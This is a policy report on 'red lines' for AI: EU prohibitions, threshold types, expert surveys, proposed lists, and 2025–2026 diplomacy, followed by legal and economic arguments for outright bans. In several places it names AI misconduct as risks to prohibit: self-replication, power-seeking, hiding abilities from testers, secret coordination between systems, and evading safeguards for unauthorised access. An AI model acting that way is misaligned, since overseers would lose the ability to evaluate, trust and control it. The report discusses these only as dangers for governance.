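# Red lines for advanced AI: prohibitions, gradual harms and measurable limits

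## What is an AI red line, and how does it differ from other limits?

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that no one may cross, whatever the expected benefit. The European Union's ban on social scoring is one example. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in ways that are unrelated or disproportionate to what they did. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has forbidden anyone to sell, deploy or use an AI system for this purpose.

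A company cannot offer such a system in the EU even if it adds human reviewers or argues that the scores would reduce fraud, and there is no licence it can apply for. The Act lets companies sell many other risky systems if they meet requirements on matters such as human oversight. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, falls into this "high-risk" category under Article 6. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* accordingly uses the term "red lines" for the Article 5 bans.

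An absolute ban still leaves room for judgement about what it covers. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as inherent violations of fundamental rights, and also explains that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment. For example, someone has to decide whether a particular system for detecting welfare fraud amounts to social scoring, but if it does, the ban applies without any further weighing. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help with such decisions.

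### Limits on use, behaviour and capability

The ban on social scoring is a use red line, which restricts what people may do with AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives mass surveillance of public spaces as another example. An AI system may well be capable of such surveillance, but no one may deploy it for that purpose. A behaviour red line restricts the system itself. The essay's example is an AI agent that must never track the neighbours' movements, even when its user asks for help with home security. The developer has to build in this refusal, and it has to withstand users' attempts to trick the system.

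Governments would enforce use red lines and behaviour red lines differently. In *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum essay from March 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI compare use red lines to other laws on human conduct, which mostly work by penalising people after a violation. For behaviour red lines, they also see a role for design requirements before release, as with other technologies.

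Other limits concern what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024. One is a limit on capability, which would rule out any AI system able to replicate or upgrade itself without humans' express approval and help. Another is a limit on behaviour, under which no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power. The difference matters for testing because a developer can look for an ability in the laboratory, while some behaviour may appear only after release.

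In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that legal prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They argue that enforcement therefore has to wait for harm. Their sample includes the EU but leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, so the ratio describes jurisdictions that mainly regulate technology built elsewhere.

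### Competing definitions

There is no agreed definition of a red line. The OECD.AI essay describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain AI behaviours and uses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, similarly defines them as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". However, its examples of prohibited behaviours include a ban on systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorisation, which restricts a capability. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes the campaign as seeking categorical prohibitions on what an AI system may be "built or used to do". The Future Society, one of the campaign's two managing organisations, explicitly includes capabilities in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of 76 experts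 in London.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of a red line to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term in a weaker sense, to mean a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments, which could fall well short of a ban.

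Schuett and colleagues use the narrowest definition, in which a red line is a threshold "defined in terms of unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations". Mitigations here are safeguards of any kind. They contrast a red line with a capability threshold, which pairs a level of ability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.

The last three words of that definition distinguish a red line from a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose tests show that a new model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. The AI company Anthropic had a capability threshold for roughly this ability in the version of its safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Reaching the threshold signalled a need to upgrade the safeguards, so the company could add filters, tighten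 security around the model and then release it. Under a red line in Schuett and colleagues' sense, the developer would have to stop even with these safeguards, because the model could still do the forbidden thing, and could continue only once the model no longer could.

Most company commitments are conditional. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, found that company safety policies share a commitment to stop deployment if a dangerous ability emerges before appropriate safeguards are in place. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The Global Call nonetheless counts such policies as red lines already taking effect. Its example is OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

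Calling this promise a red line stretches the term. A company with good enough safeguards never has to stop, so it is really a promise about safeguards. The campaigners have a practical reason for counting it as a red line. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which manages the campaign with The Future Society, wants to be able to tell governments that all the major laboratories already support some minimum red line, one of the goals in its research agenda, *AI Red Lines* (2025). A diplomat who hears that should ask whether the laboratories support a prohibition or a list of precautions.

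A developer obeys a behaviour red line against giving bioweapons advice by making the model refuse. Because refusal is a safeguard, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refuses would respect the behaviour red line and violate the capability one under Schuett and colleagues' definition. Which rule is better depends mostly on how far one trusts the refusals. According to the OECD.AI essay, developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line.

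### Risk thresholds and compute thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In civil aviation, for example, regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. CeSIA's agenda proposes at least that standard for AI risks to human survival. A risk threshold does not prohibit any particular use or ability. A system passes if its safeguards make the estimated probability of harm low enough, so the result depends on the quality of the estimate.

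A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Training computation is fairly easy to measure and check, but it is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even less reliable guide to the harm it might cause. Regulators therefore use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and a company does not break any rule by training a model above it.

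These limits can work together. A regulator might first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would exceed it, and use the amount of computation to choose which models to test for those abilities. Some proposals add an early-warning line, or yellow line, that triggers action before a system reaches the red one. The terms vary, though. OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what most others call capability thresholds.

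### What makes a good red line

Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum list three desirable properties:

- Clarity: the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and clearly offends against social norms.
- Universality: the red line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

They add that compliance should take much more engineering than a simple output filter, because they want red lines to push developers towards safer designs.

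Few candidates have all of these properties. The same essay lists nine possible behaviour red lines and concedes that several fall short. What counts as effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. Defamation law has grey areas and varies by country, and the groups that discrimination law protects also vary by country. Even the proposed ban on physical attacks on humans has a possible exception for authorised military use. An exception stated in advance does not by itself turn a red line into a trade-off, but it does make it harder to claim that the red line is universal.

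The OECD.AI essay contrasts self-replication, which is easy to identify, with power-seeking, where it is hard to know what counts. A persuasive answer might qualify as power-seeking, as might a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. The essay proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Developers would then have to prove that their systems comply. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the forum behind the five red lines of March 2024, also places the burden of proof on developers.

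### What experts think of red lines

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about all these limits between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited were from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and only about 115 people rated the statements on what companies should do when a system crosses a limit.

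The table gives average agreement that each type of limit should exist, and with one response to crossing it.

| Type of limit | What it limits | Should exist | Response to crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Abilities, given the safeguards in place | 1.13 | Add safeguards (1.23) |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Scrutinise the system further before release (1.49) |
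| Red line | Unacceptable abilities, whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Pause development and deployment (1.27) |
| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | 0.28 | Assess the risks further (0.97) |

Participants seem to have thought the difference between a red line and a capability threshold mattered. Support for a pause was 1.27 when a system crosses a red line, compared with 0.83 when it passes a capability threshold and the company cannot find adequate safeguards.

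Of the qualities a threshold of any type should have, the experts agreed most strongly on verifiability by outsiders (1.56) and almost as strongly on enforcement by government authorities (1.46). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative (0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. Jackson and colleagues would favor quantitative thresholds more strongly, since they think phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too loose to enforce consistently. The experts also wanted thresholds to be updated periodically (1.47), which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a non-negotiable prohibition.

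These figures probably overstate support for thresholds somewhat. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that they are desirable. The 1.01 for red lines measures agreement that *some* thresholds should take that form. A participant could agree with that while doubting the whole approach, and some expressed that doubt in their written comments. Most of the people invited also belonged to a network that advises on AI policy. The rankings are more informative than the absolute scores, and the low score for compute thresholds shows that participants did not agree with everything.

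### The problem of gradual harm

The prohibitions described so far all concern a recognisable action or capability of a person or system. A gradual harm, by contrast, builds up from many small effects, none of which need be serious alone. Possible examples are manipulation, the slow erosion of democracy, and over-reliance, which means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its performance or the user's interests warrant. Participants at The Future Society's meeting pointed out that psychological harms from AI vary between individuals and often appear late, which makes it hard to prove that a system caused them. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism in reporting rules for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, so these rules can miss gradual harms too.

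It is hard to place a bright line if no single conversation, post or decision is bad enough to forbid. The same difficulty may apply to extreme risks. CeSIA's agenda anticipates no sharp break between the models of 2025 and superintelligence, and warns that humanity could pass the point of no return without realising it. It proposes drawing red lines well before that point, which means forbidding things when they may still look harmless.

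## Which red lines have been proposed, and what have governments agreed?

Scientists and campaigners have published several overlapping lists of red lines for AI, but governments have agreed on far less. As of early December 2026, the European Union's bans are binding law, and the United States and China have agreed on a principle on nuclear weapons. No international treaty yet limits what an AI system may do or be able to do.

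### The scientists' list of 2024

These are the five red lines that IDAIS published in March 2024:

- Replication and improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy itself, improve itself or build an equally capable system unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- Power-seeking: it must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: it must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
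- Cyberattacks: it must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: it must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other red lines depend on the one against deception. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, but if a model can reliably hide an ability from its testers, a test that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the ability is absent.

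Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. The replication line depends on human approval, so a company could use AI heavily to build its next model without crossing it, as long as its engineers approved each step. All five lines concern weapons, hacking or loss of control over the AI. The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it, but in 2024 it did not cover surveillance, children or elections.

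They also wanted governments to enforce it. Countries would register the largest models and training runs, and a country could access global markets only if an international audit found its AI rules good enough.

### The Global Call and its missing list

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a meeting marking the UN's 80th anniversary. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have them in operation with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

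More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed when the campaign launched, according to its release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026, over 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed. The individuals included 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some individual signatories work at companies that the red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

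The campaigners give ten examples of possible red lines and endorse none of them. Six restrict what people do with AI:

- handing over nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to it
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing off an AI system as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative contact with minors
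- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The campaigners class the other four as limits on behaviour. These cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down once humans have lost control of them.

The campaign can be criticized as vague because of its reluctance to choose specific red lines. A government that wanted to comply would have no text to adopt. Many participants at the campaigners' own expert meeting also warned that red lines could be purely symbolic without technical means of checking compliance.

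The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines say on their website that scientists and diplomats must define the lines together, and that experts in each field should help draft them. They give the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which reported in March 2026 on ways AI could aid the misuse of chemicals.

The campaign's signatories include PauseAI, which advocates halting development of the most powerful AI systems, and the chief scientist of a company that builds them. Some signatories would probably not have signed a list precise enough to bind OpenAI. But the deadline is a problem because it left governments fifteen months to define the red lines as well as negotiate them.

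Some of the examples are fairly detailed. The cyberattack example covers AI agents that carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure without help, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. But the surveillance example only names the practice, so diplomats would still have to decide whether it covers, for example, cameras used to search for one missing child at a railway station.

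### What the experts in London added

The meeting was the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. The 76 experts came from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries. The Future Society split them into discussion groups and asked which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The table compares their answers with the two earlier lists.

| Domain | IDAIS | Global Call (examples) | Athens Roundtable |
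|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Unapproved self-replication or improvement; power-seeking; deception | Unapproved self-replication or improvement; systems nobody can shut down | Self-modification; access to money and computing; secret coordination between systems |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantial help with design | Systems that facilitate development | Answers that help malicious actors develop them |
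| Cyberattacks | Autonomous attacks causing serious losses | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Hidden communication; unaudited access to sensitive data |
| Military use | None | Killing without human control; nuclear launch decisions | Killing without human control; nuclear launch |
| Critical infrastructure | None | Only as a target of attack | AI that acts without human intervention |
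| Manipulation | None | Mass manipulation by superhuman persuaders; hidden impersonation | Superhuman persuasion; encouraging self-harm |
| Children's safety | None | Abuse material; manipulative contact | Ability to generate abuse material |
| Human rights | None | Social scoring; mass surveillance | AI-decided criminal sentences; political surveillance |

The list of proposed red lines now includes manipulation, children's safety and human rights, as well as weapons and loss of control. The campaigners note that AI's harms to children are cumulative and may not be visible at first, so they are proposing to prohibit some gradual harms as well as sudden catastrophes. The Athens participants went further in the same direction.

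The lists can differ sharply even where they share a heading. The Global Call's example on persuasion applies only if a system is both more persuasive than human experts and used to manipulate large populations. The Athens version would bar developers from releasing any system that has shown it can shift beliefs, or induce romantic attachment, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. An advertising company's extremely persuasive but honest chatbot might comply with the Global Call's example but violate the Athens version.

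Some of the Athens proposals are not really prohibitions. One would require whoever uses an AI system to give people a way to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives. The Future Society cautions that the proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

The campaigners see signs of convergence, reporting that the same six domains came up "independently" at each of six workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, because the campaign convened the workshops and The Future Society describes the Athens session as directly informed by the campaign. The six also omit human rights, which was one of the seven Athens domains. Yet social scoring and mass surveillance are among the few practices that nearly every government has condemned on paper.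 In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation to prohibit both.

The Athens participants also had doubts about the campaign's approach. They broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international limits for now, and that it would be more practical to write red lines into public purchasing rules, financing arrangements and the regulation of particular industries. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several preferred to have courts extend existing treaties to AI, since a new treaty might be weaker.

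### What governments said in 2026

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul that AI able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories included the United States but not China. The ministers did not prohibit anything, but they did name a specific danger.

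The campaigners had hoped for more from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, and had suggested that it produce a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. The agenda was much broader. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists its four themes as AI's opportunities, the gap in access between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, proposed a pledge on child safety, and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

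On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN in New York. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Office of the President of Finland published, they and their fellow signatories point to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They make three requests:

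- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
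- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The leaders do not say what those thresholds are, and the only response they specify for crossing one is a meeting. In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compares the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The signatories have so far asked UN members only to consider creating the institution.

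Counts of the signatories differ because leaders signed individually. The 22 names at the launch included two from Finland, Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The number of countries is therefore 20, the figure that the Office of the President of Finland gave in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent and that the statement is not binding. Other leaders can still add their names.

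Guterres welcomed the statement the same day. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also welcomed a brief by the UN's new scientific panel on AI about the loss of human control. The Global Call's organisers had hoped this panel would help define red lines.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misread the problem. He argued that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, but the EU and the US government could enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking right away. He expected the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, to end irresponsible conduct quickly.

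He is right that a treaty would be slow, but laws against hacking apply only once someone has broken into a computer. A capability red line is supposed to apply before that.

In November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, for a further declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Finnish and Norwegian statement with helping to lay the groundwork, and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers also agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to shut down their models. The French communiqué included no timetable or penalties.

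France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, criticised the declaration as weak.

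### The United States and China

An agreement without the United States and China would not cover most of the strongest models. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. At home, his administration relies on a voluntary accord with AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the accord's next steps.

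China's leaders speak more favourably of international rules, and the Global Call's organisers count Premier Li Qiang as a supporter of binding guardrails. In November 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But China did not join the launch of the Finnish and Norwegian statement.

The US and China have found it easier to deal with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After meeting Xi in November, Trump announced that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate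 them or how they would apply.

The clearest agreement between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The Global Call lists this as a red line the two countries have already accepted.

The 2024 principle covers only who decides, not how far AI may shape what that person sees. Athens participants worried that AI analysis could shorten the time for a decision until human oversight meant very little. A president with four minutes to accept a machine's warning of an attack, for example, would still be in control under the principle. Participants also doubted that an outsider could tell a real decision from automatic approval. They proposed an international ban on any AI system able to trigger a launch by itself. This would at least give inspectors something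 to look for, but it would not give the president more time to decide.

Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account in the same report is more general and does not mention military decisions. The limit on autonomous action would depend largely on what counts as "major", since a drone that picks out and kills one soldier may not qualify.

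### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended without binding rules. Of all the red lines on the campaigners' list, this one should have been the most ready for a treaty, since diplomats had been discussing it for more than a decade and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

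Nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries in the U.N. talks on autonomous weapons wanted legally binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Arms-producing countries, including the United States, Israel and Russia, objected, which was enough to block the rules because the forum works by unanimity. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Countries instead agreed to take two more years to "elaborate" on a possible accord, which they could still decide to make optional.

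The talks are evidence against one of the campaign's main arguments. Its organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator, arguing that even rival states want to avoid disasters that cross borders. That may be true of engineered pandemics, which could harm everyone, but it is not true of a weapon that a government expects to use against somebody else. In Ukraine, for example, many drones already use AI to control the last 500 metres of an attack.

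The organisers can point to the treaty banning landmines, which a coalition of smaller powers and campaigners brought about while the largest military powers stayed out. The nearly 100 countries in favour of binding rules could try the same approach, but such a treaty would not bind the armies with the most advanced weapons.

Anthropic has upheld this red line, although governments have not. According to the campaigners, it refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter asking their employers to keep to the same limits.

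### Will governments meet the deadline?

Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline of 31 December 2026 for having red lines in operation, with enforcement. As of 5 December, they had not agreed on what the lines are. They also look set to miss the easier target in the campaign's plan, which was for a group of willing states to launch treaty negotiations by the end of the year, or for someone to initiate a UN General Assembly resolution inviting them. The signatories of the September and November statements are the obvious candidates for such a group, but neither statement opens negotiations.

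The one large summit still to come is the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two could use it to put something in writing about their joint guardrails. A wider deal looks unlikely. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cited sources who said that Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's agenda and regarded the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

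Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading priority. The talks on autonomous weapons run until 2028.

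## Why prohibit something outright instead of weighing each case?

Instead of setting red lines, a regulator could judge each AI system on its own risks and benefits. That would leave room for useful exceptions, and governments might find it easier to agree on. Supporters of prohibitions argue that a fixed line is easier to follow, can prevent irreversible harm, helps rivals to hold back together and is harder to bargain away. Each of their arguments depends on conditions that sudden disasters meet more often than slow harms do.

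### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave part of that decision to a court or regulator afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to decide what it requires before anyone acts. A standard usually costs more to use, because each driver must work out what is reasonable and a judge must then do the same.

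A precise rule is therefore worth its extra cost if people use it often enough. Suppose a rule on an AI practice costs €2 million more to write than a general standard, but saves €10,000 in legal advice and court time on each decision. The rule becomes cheaper after 200 decisions. Thousands of employers and police forces might face a question about face recognition, but only a handful of companies can train the most powerful models. On cost alone, the case for a rule is stronger for everyday uses of AI than for the extreme risks that most campaigners worry about.

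Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires, whereas the requirements of a standard are fully settled only after they have acted. That is a serious drawback if the act is releasing a dangerous model. A standard also makes it easier for companies to exaggerate how expensive a safer design would be, since they know their own costs better than the regulator does.

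The disadvantage of deciding in advance is that lawmakers will get some cases wrong. A rule may be too broad and forbid harmless conduct, or too narrow and permit harmful conduct. The EU's ban on predictive policing could do both. It applies when a prediction rests solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics (Randolph and Rotenberg, *The AI Red Line Challenge*, 2024).

The ban would cover software that predicts who will commit burglary from people's age, address and employment record, even if it were more accurate than officers' hunches and sent them to fewer innocent people's doors. If the police also fed in a witness's report of a man near a burgled house, the prediction would no longer rest *solely* on a profile, so the ban might not apply, even if the profile still determined nearly all of the result. A police force might therefore be able to keep its software by adding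 such reports.

Deleting "solely" would close that gap, but it might also stop detectives from using software to compare a suspect's record with evidence from the scene. A standard that forbade "unjustified" predictions could in principle lead to the right result in all these situations. But somebody would have to bring a case first, probably after the police had already acted on the predictions.

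In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues worry more about how case-by-case regulation works in practice. They argue that industry has turned audits and assessments under privacy law into box-ticking, and could do the same with AI. They also point out that fixing a system's flaws may not make it acceptable, because a system that works equally well on everyone can still help its owner manipulate or dominate people. Lawmakers who begin by discussing safeguards may never consider whether the system should exist.

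This is a good argument for enforceable law, but it only partly supports bright lines. Hartzog and colleagues reserve outright prohibitions for the most dangerous designs and uses. They also recommend flexible duties of loyalty and care, which are standards rather than bright lines.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Randolph and Rotenberg offer lawn darts as a precedent for acting early. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the game in 1988 after just a few deaths. The agency could still learn from those deaths before acting, because one dart can injure only a few people and shops can stop selling darts. Regulators might have no second chance after an engineered pandemic or an AI system's escape from human control.

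A government can repeal a ban on something harmless, but it cannot undo a catastrophe it permitted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar legal argument. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of proof does not excuse inaction against a grave threat. The paper applies this principle to human rights law and concludes that states have an international obligation to address the threat from AI.

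*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a catastrophe must be to justify holding back. It models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. It sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to that benefit.

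In a simplified version, a state is sure to win if it races without losing control, and gains nothing if it pauses. If winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −C, a 15% risk of losing control gives racing an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, which is positive until C reaches about 5.7. The state's leaders should therefore race if they think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, and pause if they think it would be 100 times as bad. At a 1% risk, the break-even value of C rises to 99. Both break-even values would be lower if the state might still win after pausing.

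This calculation is a way of weighing harms against benefits, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the expected benefit. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify a red line. One must also believe that the harm would outweigh any plausible benefit, or that nobody can be trusted to weigh the two. The second belief is reasonable for AI, because the companies that know most about a model also profit from a low estimate of its risk.

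Precaution can do harm too. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Some of the harm from delay is also irreversible. If a ban holds up a medicine for five years, repealing it does nothing for patients who have already died. Humanity would survive a late medicine, which is a convincing reason to accept the delay if the ban guards against extinction, but a much weaker one if it guards against a large harm short of extinction. The harm from delay is also a reason to prefer narrow bans, because forbidding AI help with weaponising a virus delays medicine much less than forbidding superintelligence might.

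Delay is also more useful if something improves in the meantime. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that hold back can still advance quite quickly. But if the risk is low, they lose more by waiting than they gain.

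A pause can also come too late to remove the danger. In the model, a system already ahead of safety research keeps creating risk until the research catches up, even if both firms stop development. This supports drawing a red line some way before the danger begins.

### Helping rivals to stop together

A country that gives up a dangerous technology alone may fall behind one that does not. A red line could help by giving everyone the same place to stop. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experiments that economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed with climate change in mind.

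In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), 500 students in Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then chose how many chips to buy. Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. For the others, a computerised wheel picked the required number afterwards from a range centred on 150.

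| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 100–200 version, the best group had a 7% chance and the other nine had none.

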